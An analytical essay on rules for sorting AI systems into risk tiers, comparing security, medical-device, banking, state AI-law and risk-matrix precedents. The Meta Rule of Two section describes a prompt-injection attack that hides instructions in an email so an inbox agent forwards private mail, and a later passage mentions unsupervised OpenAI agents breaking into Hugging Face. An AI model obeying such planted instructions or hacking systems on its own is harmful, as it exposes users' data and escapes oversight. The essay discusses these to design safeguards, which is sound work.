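With twelve dimensions and a 20% chance on each, this is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%.

| Chance of a high score on each dimension | 1 dimension | 4 dimensions | 12 dimensions |
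|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 46% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 72% |
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 93% |

If a high score on any one of twelve independent dimensions puts an agent in the top tier, a designer who wants to keep that tier to 10% of agents must set each threshold so high that only about 0.9% of agents reach it. The lowest tier also shrinks, because an agent must score 1 on every dimension to be in it. If half of all agents scored 1 on any given dimension, only one in 4,096 would score 1 on all twelve.

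Real dimensions are not independent, and the top tier is less inflated when high scores cluster in the same agents. If the same 20% of agents scored high on every dimension, the top tier would contain 20% of agents. The seven scored examples fall between independence and complete overlap. Of their 84 scores, 11 (13%) are 3s, which would put 81% of agents in the top tier if the scores were independent. The actual share is four out of seven, or 57%. Seven invented profiles are weak evidence, but a company could do the same calculation on its own inventory before adopting the thresholds.

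Adding a dimension to an any-one rule can raise a system's tier but never lower it, whereas adding questions to Canada's questionnaire can lower a system's level. Random scoring errors add to this inflation, because a single upward error can raise the tier. The rule uses only the highest score, so it doesn't double-count dimensions that measure nearly the same thing, as a sum or product would.

### The high-water mark

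Regulators outside AI have long used rules that apply when any one criterion is met. The EU AI Act does the same when it classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it meets "any of the following conditions", as do company safety policies that set a separate threshold for each danger. The older rules are useful examples because people have had years to criticize them.

US federal agencies rate their computer systems low, moderate or high on confidentiality, integrity (keeping information correct) and availability. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, usually called FIPS 199, defines the ratings by the damage a failure could do. A low rating for confidentiality, for example, means that a leak would have a limited adverse effect on the organisation or individuals.

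Agencies take the maximum twice. They first rate a system on each objective, using the highest rating among the types of information it holds. Knox Systems' *FIPS 199* quotes the standard's requirement that these ratings "shall be the highest values (i.e., high water mark)". A companion standard, FIPS 200, then makes the whole system high-impact if any one of the three ratings is high. Knox Systems, which sells compliance services, gives the example of police investigation files. NIST rates these high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability, so a system that holds them is high-impact.

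The highest rating determines the minimum set of security controls, from about 150 for a low-impact system to about 370 for a high-impact one. NIST says it uses the highest rating because the three objectives depend on each other, so a breach of one usually affects the rest. An intruder who can alter a police database can probably read it too. This dependence justifies the rule better than the importance of each objective does, because it explains how one weakness leads to the others.

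Letting any one dimension set the tier doesn't suit every system. Suppose a public website gives flood warnings. It must never go down, but nothing on it is secret. Its high rating for availability also brings in stricter controls for protecting secrets, which cost money and do little for the people who rely on the warnings.

NIST's remedy is to let agencies tailor their controls. Agencies record all three ratings, in a format set out in *Selecting security control baselines*, a chapter of NIST's catalogue of controls, so the ratings are still available after they have chosen the overall level. If a control serves only confidentiality, and confidentiality is rated low, the agency may replace it with the weaker version from the lower level or remove it, provided a risk assessment supports the change. The US committee that sets rules for national security systems went further and abandoned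 the high-water mark. Its instruction, CNSSI 1253, keeps the three ratings separate and selects controls for each, partly to reduce the need for tailoring afterwards.

### The strictest rule for medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, using 22 rules about matters such as how long a device stays in the body. When several rules fit one device, "the strictest rule and sub-rule resulting in the higher classification shall apply" (Annex VIII, clause 3.5, as printed in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*). Similarly, under the preceding clause, the class of a device that isn't mainly for one part of the body depends on the most critical use that the manufacturer specifies. Users of a worksheet from IPEM, a British institute for medical physicists and engineers, start at Rule 22, work backwards and take the highest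 class.

Any one rule is enough here, but a rule can join several conditions. Rule 8 puts most implants in class IIb but moves them to class III if they are in direct contact with the heart or the central nervous system. A device must therefore both be an implant and have that contact to reach class III by this route. Rules based on the pathways to AI harm need the same structure, with AND between the conditions in each rule and OR between the rules. A regulator who copies only the strictest-rule clause and applies it to separate scores leaves out the joined conditions that deal with combinations.

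A higher class can be expensive because, depending on the class, an independent "notified body" must assess the device before it goes on sale. In a proposal to revise the regulation, the European Commission describes how a shortage of these bodies created bottlenecks when the law took effect. The number has since reached 51. The Commission is criticizing the whole system rather than clause 3.5, but the clause adds to the queue whenever it moves a device into a class that needs more checks. Software companies object more specifically to Rule 11, which puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. Much of that software was in class I under the previous law.

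One remedy is to keep a product in its class but reduce the duties that come with it. For implants in class IIb, an assessor must normally examine the technical documentation of every device, but the regulation exempts a list of familiar products such as sutures, staples, dental fillings and screws. The list caused some confusion about whether everything on it was in class IIb. RAPS's *MDCG updates guidance on device classification, EMDN and supply disruptions* reports that, under new EU guidance, not every listed product is in that class, and manufacturers must classify each one by its own purpose.

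### The bank categories of 2019

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, introduced four categories of large banks in November 2019. Category I, the strictest, contains the banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system, and the Fed identifies them with a points score like the Basel Committee's. The other categories use any-one rules above a minimum size:

| Category | Condition, for banks with at least $100 billion in assets |
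|---|---|
| II | $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity |
| III | $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in any one of: nonbank assets, short-term wholesale funding, off-balance-sheet exposure |
| IV | Everyone else |

Short-term wholesale funding is money from large lenders who can withdraw it quickly. Off-balance-sheet exposure includes promises to lend. The rule combines AND with OR, so a bank with $90 billion in assets stays out of all these categories however much it has promised to lend. This floor limits tier inflation because it excludes small institutions before the any-one test applies.

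Leaving a category is harder than entering it. Under eCFR's *Categorization of banking organizations*, a bank generally has to be below every threshold for its category in each of the last four quarters, although being below the $100 billion floor for four quarters is also enough.

The Fed considered using the points score for all four categories. Most commenters preferred separate indicators, which they found simpler and more transparent, and the Fed agreed. It also had some evidence that size alone is dangerous. Its staff estimated that trouble at one bank with $100 billion in deposits would reduce quarterly economic growth by about 107%, enough to turn it slightly negative, while trouble at five banks with $20 billion each would reduce growth by about 22%. One commenter objected that the analysis measured bank stress badly.

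Banks complained that the indicators catch harmless activities. Brokerage subsidiaries, for example, often hold large amounts of US government bonds, which count as nonbank assets although they are among the safest investments. The Fed refused to make exceptions. It argued that the indicators measure how complex a bank is as well as how likely its assets are to lose value, that exceptions would make the system less transparent, and that the requirements already take safer assets into account. A bank with many safe bonds is still in Category III, but can meet the requirements more easily.

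Fixed dollar thresholds cause a slower kind of inflation. A bank with $60 billion of cross-border activity in 2019 that grew by 5% a year would pass $75 billion after five years, even if the whole economy had grown at the same rate. In July 2026 the regulation still used the 2019 thresholds, but the Fed plans to change them. Walker (2026), in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*, names Deutsche Bank's US business and American Express among the banks likely to benefit. In October, Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reported that the size at which tougher standards apply would rise. On 1 December, the Fed's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that the Fed was preparing a proposal to adjust fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel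 III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

Others think the categories are already too lenient. Silicon Valley Bank had more than $200 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, but it was in Category IV because it was below every other threshold. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, blames decisions by the Fed's board for the conditions that led to the failure. One of the bank's main problems was a large fall in the value of its bonds, which none of the indicators measures. An any-one rule can't detect a risk that its indicators don't measure, however low the thresholds are.

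US regulators have since proposed to address this by changing banks' duties rather than the categories. A March 2026 proposal would require banks in Categories III and IV to include most of their "accumulated other comprehensive income" in their capital, with five years to adjust (Orrick, 2026). This item covers gains and losses on bonds that a bank holds for possible sale, so a fall in their value would reduce the bank's capital before it sold them.

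### Systems that are fairly high on everything

The bank categories can place a smaller bank under stricter rules than a larger one. A bank with $120 billion in assets and $80 billion in off-balance-sheet exposure is in Category III. A bank with $240 billion in assets and $70 billion on each of the other four indicators is in the less strict Category IV, although it is twice as large and close to every limit.

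With a threshold of 4, the office assistant (3,3,3,3) also stays outside the top tier, although it can misuse thousands of mailboxes without anyone approving its actions. The lab model is in the top tier, although it has no tools. The any-one rule compares each score with its own threshold, regardless of what the other dimensions make possible. Liu and colleagues' framework has the same gap. It puts an agent with a 2 on all twelve dimensions in the middle tier, and an agent with eleven 1s and a single 3 in the top tier. A group of agents gets the tier of its riskiest member, so five middle-tier agents that pass work to each other remain in the middle tier, whatever they can do together.

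A regulator could bring the office assistant into the top tier by lowering the threshold on every dimension from 4 to 3. Four dimensions with four levels each give 256 possible combinations of scores, and 175 of them (68%) include at least one 4. With a threshold of 3, the top tier would grow to 240 combinations (94%), including a system that scores (3,1,1,1). Lowering only one threshold would add fewer combinations, but the top tier would still take in every system at the new level on that dimension.

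A second trigger for combinations is more precise. The regulator could keep the threshold of 4 and add systems that score at least 3 on both autonomy and tool access. This brings in the office assistant and only eight other combinations, for a total of 184, or 72%. All nine are agents that can act on outside systems with little supervision, which is the reason for worrying about the office assistant in the first place. (The percentages count combinations, and some will be far more common than others among real systems.)

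The extra trigger can't remove systems that were wrongly placed in the top tier. The voice remote and the sealed researcher would stay there because each still has a score of 4. To move them to a lower tier, a regulator would have to raise a threshold, write an exemption, or require a second condition alongside the high score.

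## Rules that require all dimensions, or a set number

A counting rule puts a system in the tier if at least k of its n dimensions reach their thresholds. The any-one rule is the case k = 1, and the all-required rule is the case k = n. Under the all-required rule, a single score below its threshold keeps a system out of the tier.

Of the 256 possible combinations of four scores from 1 to 4, these are the numbers that enter the tier:

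| Passes required | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-one) | 240 (94%) | 175 (68%) |
| 2 | 176 (69%) | 67 (26%) |
| 3 | 80 (31%) | 13 (5%) |
| 4 (all-required) | 16 (6%) | 1 (0.4%) |

Two rules can produce tiers of similar size that contain different systems. Requiring three scores of at least 3 includes the office assistant (3,3,3,3) but excludes the sealed researcher (4,4,1,1), while requiring two scores of 4 does the opposite.

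When a rule requires systems to meet a threshold on every dimension, adding a dimension can only remove systems from the tier, which is the reverse of tier inflation. If 20% of systems meet each of four independent thresholds, only 0.16% meet all four. One score mistakenly set below its threshold exempts a dangerous system, and an assessor who finds one low score can skip the remaining dimensions.

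Requiring a minimum score on every dimension is right when the harm can't occur unless every condition is met. If even one condition is unnecessary, the rule can exclude systems that could still cause the harm. For example, with a threshold of 3 on all four dimensions, the plant agent (2,3,1,4) stays out of the tier partly because only a few engineers use it.

### Compute and revenue in three state laws

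California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

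The two thresholds create two tiers. A developer that exceeds only the compute threshold must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that exceeds both thresholds must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

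New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to an article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site. The act also covered some smaller models that learned from the output of larger ones. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

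Illinois followed in July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require annual independent audits. The table draws on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
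| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the upper tier | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Upper tier only, from 2028 |

The thresholds are identical, but the revenue threshold matters most in Illinois because of the audit. A developer with $499 million in revenue would have to send the state a short report on each model, and one with $501 million would also have to pay for an outside audit every year.

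Neither condition measures autonomy, reach or tool access. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. A company that connects a model to a chemical plant's valves therefore has no duties under these laws unless it also trained a frontier model.

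### Does revenue belong in the test?

Compute is an imperfect indicator of danger, while revenue measures only the ability to comply. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* makes this fairly clear. It describes a review of the definitions, due by 1 January 2027, in which the department must consider how to keep the upper tier aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers".

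Requiring both conditions means that a developer's low revenue can exempt a dangerous model from the upper tier. Suppose a company with $400 million in revenue trains a model that exceeds the compute threshold and could help someone make a biological weapon. The company has to publish which languages the model supports but doesn't have to say whether it assessed that risk.

The main defence of the revenue test is that it spares small firms a regulatory burden. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quotes a letter in which Anthropic argued that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens. The concern about burdens is reasonable, since the cost of a safety framework or an audit doesn't shrink in proportion to the company. But the lower likelihood that small companies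 will develop powerful models can't justify the revenue test, because the compute threshold has already excluded everyone without a very large model.

Legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. They still raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million during negotiations, one of several changes the committee says were made to address opponents' concerns.

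The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups, which opposed the bill, thought the revenue condition made it worse. They argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a highly capable model with far fewer resources than its American rivals. But that model would have fallen below the compute threshold, so it would have been exempt even without the revenue condition. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of the one that made it famous in January 2025, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using 37 billion parameters for each. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

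The opponents also quoted the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which cautions against thresholds based on the size of the developer. According to the report, they may miss small developers of risky models and catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Requiring both conditions still misses the small developers, but it solves the problem of the huge companies, because a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue isn't covered unless it trains a frontier model.

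Revenue is also a doubtful measure of resources. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. A start-up can pay that with investors' money before it has sold anything. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product on the market. If a company like that trained a frontier model, it would be in the lower tier despite its funding. New York's original spending test would probably have covered it.

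For now, the exemption probably matters little, because most companies known to have trained models above 10²⁶ operations earn far more than $500 million. It will matter more as computing gets cheaper and smaller firms pass the compute threshold. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the limited scope but says the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice, still treats which companies the law should cover as one of the main design choices.

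A better arrangement would base the tier on the model's danger and consider the developer's resources when deciding how it must meet its duties. A small company in the upper tier could get more time to write its framework, or the state could pay for part of its audit. Paying for audits would cost public money, and a small company would still have more paperwork than today. The benefit is that it would have to assess its model's risk and publish a summary.

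### Europe's test for gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on the power of large online platforms, uses an all-required rule that fits its purpose better. A company is a "gatekeeper" only if it meets three requirements: it has a significant impact on the EU market, it provides a service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and its position is entrenched or soon will be. Gatekeepers have extra duties, such as not ranking their own products above those of competitors.

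The law presumes that a company meets them if it passes these thresholds:

| Requirement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Significant impact | €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover in each of the last three years, or a market value of €75 billion; and the same service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched position | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three years |

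Requiring all three conditions makes sense here because the harm the law addresses arises only when all three are met. A large company without a gateway can't block other businesses' access to customers, and businesses can more easily leave a gateway whose popularity lasts only a year. Company size is part of the problem in competition law in a way it isn't for dangerous AI models.

The thresholds also create only a presumption, and the European Commission can depart from them in both directions. Google's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser all met the thresholds, but in September 2023 the Commission accepted the companies' arguments that these services were not important gateways. In April 2024 it designated Apple's iPadOS, even though it had too few end users to meet the threshold. The number of end users was close to the threshold and likely to rise, and iPadOS had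 eleven times the required number of business users.

A rule that requires every dimension needs this kind of exception more than most rules, because it leaves out a system that is far above every threshold except one. Earlier versions of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The final version replaced this power with yearly recommendations to the legislature, so covering a dangerous system that falls just outside the rule requires a new law.

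### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published a rule for its own and other companies' AI agents in October 2025, under the title *Agents Rule of Two*. It deals with prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. An agent has up to three risky properties:

- A: it processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
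- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent may have any two of these in a session without supervision. If it needs all three, a person must approve its actions or there must be some other reliable check. The name suggests a counting rule with k = 2, but the trigger for supervision is all three properties, which makes this an all-required rule. (Meta's framework for its most advanced models uses similar logic when it asks whether a model has every capability that a threat requires.)

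Suppose an attacker emails an agent that manages someone's inbox, hiding instructions in the message to collect private emails and forward them. The attack works only if the agent reads messages from strangers (A), can open the private emails (B) and can send them out (C), so removing any one of these properties stops it. Meta adopted this approach because nobody can yet reliably detect prompt injections. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, also from October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

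Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, praised the rule but found a mistake in it within days. Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", but Willison pointed out that an agent with A and C can do damage without private data, because an attacker can make it change something. An exception for that pair would fix the problem but make the rule less simple. One of the rule's designers replied that B covers any system that matters, so an agent without B could change things only somewhere harmless, such as an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

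The reply answers the objection, but the rule's result now depends heavily on what a company calls sensitive. If a company takes B to mean only access to confidential data, it may fail to supervise an agent that can post anything on its public website.

The office assistant has all three properties if it reads emails from outside the company, so Meta's rule would require supervision, although an any-one rule with a threshold of 4 leaves it out of the top tier. The plant agent might not need supervision. If it reads only the plant's own sensors and instructions from the plant's engineers, it lacks property A, and Meta's rule lets it open valves alone. Prompt injection may well be unlikely there, but the agent can still make a mistake. Meta warns that its rule doesn't protect against agents' errors or excessive permissions, so using it as a general test of risk would be a misuse.

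### Counting autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, proposed that a system's tier equal the number of these properties that are strong in it: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A separate limit on computing power overrides the count.

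| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strong property | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two | Registration | Official approval of an assessment that puts the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Formal verification (a mathematical proof) that the system meets requirements such as staying under control |
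| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Any one of the properties is enough for Tier 1, while Tier 3 requires all of them. The Institute argues that the properties are most dangerous together, because a system that is expert at most things and acts on its own could do what a person can do, but faster and in many copies.

The proposal applies the count to three systems. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is better than any human at that task but is neither general nor autonomous, so it is in Tier 1. OpenAI's GPT-3 is also in Tier 1, because it could attempt almost anything but did much of it badly. OpenAI's o3 was general and reached expert level on science questions, so it is in Tier 2.

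The Institute's definitions also produce a result that seems less sensible. They list MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and Atari games, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence, which puts it in Tier 2 with o3. Its developer would have to register this game-playing program and give the authorities a numerical limit on its risk of major harm. The count treats both systems as equally general because both meet the definition, although o3 can handle a far wider range of tasks.

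The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would be in Tier 3. They carried out a long attack without supervision, ran on general-purpose models, and hacked at a level at least close to that of an expert. But an agent that spends the night fixing bugs in a company's accounting software could meet the same three definitions, as could many of the leading agents of late 2026. The count can't distinguish among these agents because it has no higher level.

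The compute limit wouldn't restore the distinction for long. Grok 4, from July 2025, used about half the compute it allows. At the yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, a frontier model a year later would use two and a half times the limit and be prohibited.

The Institute might answer that this result is intended. It considers systems that are strong in all three properties too dangerous to release until someone can prove they are controllable, so it may not mind if every leading agent is in Tier 3. This position is consistent, but it makes the scheme mainly a barrier to advanced agents. A regulator that expects to allow some of them still needs a way to decide which to watch most closely.

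### What poverty researchers learned about counting

Economists who measure poverty by more than income face the same choice of whether to require deprivation in any, all or some dimensions. In *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011), Sabina Alkire and James Foster describe the two extremes. The "union" method counts people as poor if they are deprived in any one dimension, such as health, schooling or housing, and the "intersection" method counts them only if they are deprived in all of them. With many dimensions, the union method can class most of a population as poor, while the intersection method misses people who are destitute but healthy.

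The Alkire-Foster method of measuring poverty uses two kinds of cutoff. Each dimension has a cutoff that determines whether a person is deprived in it, and another cutoff sets how many deprivations make a person poor. The dimensions can have different weights. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes with researchers at Oxford, uses this method and counts people as poor if their weighted deprivations reach a third of the total.

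Alkire and Foster count deprivations partly because much of the data is ordinal, such as a ranking of toilets from worst to best, and counting only requires deciding which types fall below the cutoff. Likewise, relabelling the top level changed the order of the test systems by sum, but it doesn't change any of their counts at a threshold of 3.

A simple poverty rate doesn't rise when a poor person becomes deprived in another dimension. Alkire and Foster therefore multiply the rate by the average share of dimensions in which poor people are deprived. Suppose three people in ten are poor, and they are deprived in two, three and four of four dimensions. The average share is 75%, so the index is 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. If the person with two deprivations gets a third, the rate stays at 30% but the index rises to 0.25. A company could use the same calculation on its inventory of agents to notice when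 those in the top tier gain additional risky properties.

The common objection is that counting ignores depth. A person just below the income cutoff and a person with no income both have one deprivation. Alkire and Foster offer other versions of their index that include the distance below each cutoff, but these only work with data where distances are meaningful, such as income but not a ranking of toilets. Among AI systems, the office assistant (3,3,3,3) and the public agent (4,4,4,4) likewise have the same count at a threshold of 3. A second count at a threshold of 4 gives 0 for the assistant and 4 for the agent, without assuming anything about the size of the steps between scores.

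Counting works better for poverty than for AI risk. Illness is bad for a person whatever else they lack, so it is reasonable for each deprivation to add to the count. But most of the AI dimensions are harmful only in particular combinations, which is why the dangerous warehouse agent and the harmless voice remote got the same count. Mistakes about individual cases also matter less in a national poverty rate, where many cancel out, than in a decision about how closely to supervise one agent.

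Poverty researchers check how much their results change when they vary the number of deprivations required, a practice worth copying. With a threshold of 3, all five test systems are in the tier if they must pass on only one dimension. Requiring two passes excludes the lab model and the mass chatbot, and requiring three also excludes the plant agent. Requiring four gives the same result as requiring three. A regulator choosing between two and three is therefore deciding whether an unsupervised agent that can open valves in a chemical plant belongs in the tier, and should probably start from that question.

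## Risk matrices and the case against them

A lookup table lets a regulator start from individual cases, because someone sets the tier for each combination of scores directly. The most common kind is the risk matrix, a grid with one score along each side and a colour in every cell. Usually the rows stand for how likely an event is and the columns for how bad it would be, and the colours run from green (acceptable) through yellow to red (requires action). The same format works for any two dimensions, such as autonomy and tool access:

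| | Tools 1 | Tools 2 | Tools 3 | Tools 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy 4 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Autonomy 3 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Autonomy 2 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Autonomy 1 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

In this table, the sealed researcher (autonomy 4, tools 1) and the voice remote (autonomy 1, tools 4) are green, while the warehouse agent, the plant agent and the office assistant are red. A system that scores 2 on both dimensions is yellow, which puts it above the sealed researcher. Adding the scores would reverse that order, with 5 for the sealed researcher and 4 for the other system, and multiplying them would give both systems 4. The table sets the color for each pair of scores directly, so nobody has to find a formula that produces the same ranking.

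Some organisations don't use this freedom. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army matrix whose cells contain scores from 1.0 to 4.4 as well as colours. Wall describes the scores as weighted products, but each equals 0.4 × likelihood + 0.6 × consequence, and the colours change at fixed totals. The matrix is therefore an additive rule in table form. Wall also argues that the colours are meaningless unless the decision maker chose them, because they depend on how much that person wants to avoid each outcome. For AI tiers, a legislature or a company's board should therefore approve the cells, not only the consultant who designs the form.

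### Cox's three conditions

The best-known criticism of risk matrices comes from Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, which examines when the colours agree with the underlying risks. Cox takes the risk of an event to be its probability multiplied by its severity, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The blog post Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* goes through the argument, which starts from three conditions:

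- Weak consistency: every event in a red cell has a higher risk than every event in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small increase in probability and severity can't take an event straight from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: events with equal risk have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, because lines of equal risk are curved and the borders of cells are straight, so Cox requires it only approximately, and only for red and green.

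Weak consistency implies that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. On a graph of probability against severity, all the points with a given risk lie on a curve that slopes downwards, since a more severe event has the same risk only if it is less likely. If the two cells shared an edge, the curve through the middle of that edge would run through both. Part of the green cell would lie above the curve and part of the red cell below it, so some green events would have a higher risk than some red ones, which weak consistency rules out.

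It also implies that no cell in the left column or the bottom row can be red. Those cells extend down to a severity or probability of 0, so each contains events with almost no risk, while the green cell in the bottom left corner contains events with higher risk.

A matrix therefore needs at least three colours, and a 2×2 grid can't satisfy betweenness. When all three conditions hold, the left column and the bottom row must be entirely green, and the second column and second row can't contain any red. A 3×3 matrix then has only one possible three-colour scheme, with five green cells, three yellow and one red in the top right corner. A 4×4 matrix also has only one, which is used in the autonomy and tools table above. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, reports that a 5×5 matrix has two.

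Even these schemes reliably separate only red from green. In a 4×4 matrix with equally wide bands, green events have a risk of at most 0.25 and red events have a risk of at least 0.25. But a 24% chance of the worst possible outcome is green, with a risk of 0.24, while a 26% chance of an outcome about a quarter as bad is yellow, with a risk of only 0.07. Yellow serves to separate red from green, and doesn't reliably mean medium risk.

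Cox's proof depends on multiplying the two dimensions, so it applies to AI only where harm is roughly their product. Autonomy and tool access seem to fit. The earlier condition for misuse, a capability of at least 3 and a breadth of at least 2, breaks Cox's rules because it puts red cells in the second row. This is defensible because one malicious user is enough to cause harm. An any-one rule breaks them further, because a 4 on one dimension makes a cell red even when the other score is 1. Anyone who draws such a table is assuming that harm is not the product of the two scores.

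### Range compression and reversed rankings

Cox uses the term "range compression" for the way a matrix gives very different risks the same rating. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, describe an oil-drilling matrix whose highest category of loss starts at $20 million. A $50 billion loss, roughly the scale of BP's after the Macondo blowout, would be in the same category as a $21 million loss. Cells with an upper limit also group unequal risks together. The cell for a 20–40% chance of losing $1–5 million covers expected losses from $0.2 million to $2 million.

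The same drilling matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Its designers scored three possible outcomes of losing drilling fluid in a well, and Thomas and colleagues multiplied the scores, a method other companies use. Each loss in the table is the midpoint of its category, and the figure for a blowout assumes that the top category ends at $80 million.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Scores | Product of scores |
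|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid loss | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 and 4 | 20 |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 and 5 | 15 |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 and 6 | 12 |

The scores rank the three risks in the reverse order of their expected losses, because each step up the loss scale multiplies the loss by about four but adds only one point to the score. The colours don't correct this, since severe fluid loss is red and the other two are yellow. A company that followed the matrix would deal with the blowout last, although its expected loss is twice as large as either of the others.

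A reversal can also understate frequent small harms. Krisper repeats an example from Cox in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the small spills would get a medium rating and the large one a high rating. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. An AI agent that makes a trivial billing error on every invoice could cost its customers more than one that makes a single expensive mistake a year, yet get a lower rating.

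### When severe events are the rare ones

Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe events tend to be rarer. Suppose the two always add up to 0.75, and a 2×2 matrix divides each scale at 0.5. An event is low-risk if both scores are below 0.5, and medium-risk if one is above.

An event with a frequency of 0.35 and a severity of 0.40 is then low-risk, although its risk is 0.14. One with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is medium-risk, although its risk is 0.065. The matrix puts every such pair in the wrong order, because the low-risk events all have risks between 0.125 and 0.141 and the medium-risk ones are all below 0.125. Using it to pick the riskier event is therefore worse than tossing a coin, which would be right half the time.

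Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that negative correlation between frequency and severity is probably common, because people work hardest to prevent the worst events. They tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Yet their matrix, which had more levels than Cox's, correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones. A reversal appeared only after they added four hypothetical infections that fitted the trend in the data. However, the low category covered risks that differed by a factor of a thousand.

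Capability and breadth could be negatively correlated among AI systems, because a developer may keep its most capable model in-house or offer it to a few partners while a cheaper, weaker one serves the public. Regulation could strengthen this pattern if a tier's duties discourage developers from releasing very capable models widely. Few systems would then score high on both dimensions, just as screening has made dangerous infections rare in donated blood. If harm depends on capability multiplied by breadth, the most dangerous system may then be a fairly capable model with a fairly large public, and a coarse matrix could rank it lowest. The office assistant is in a similar position under the any-one rule.

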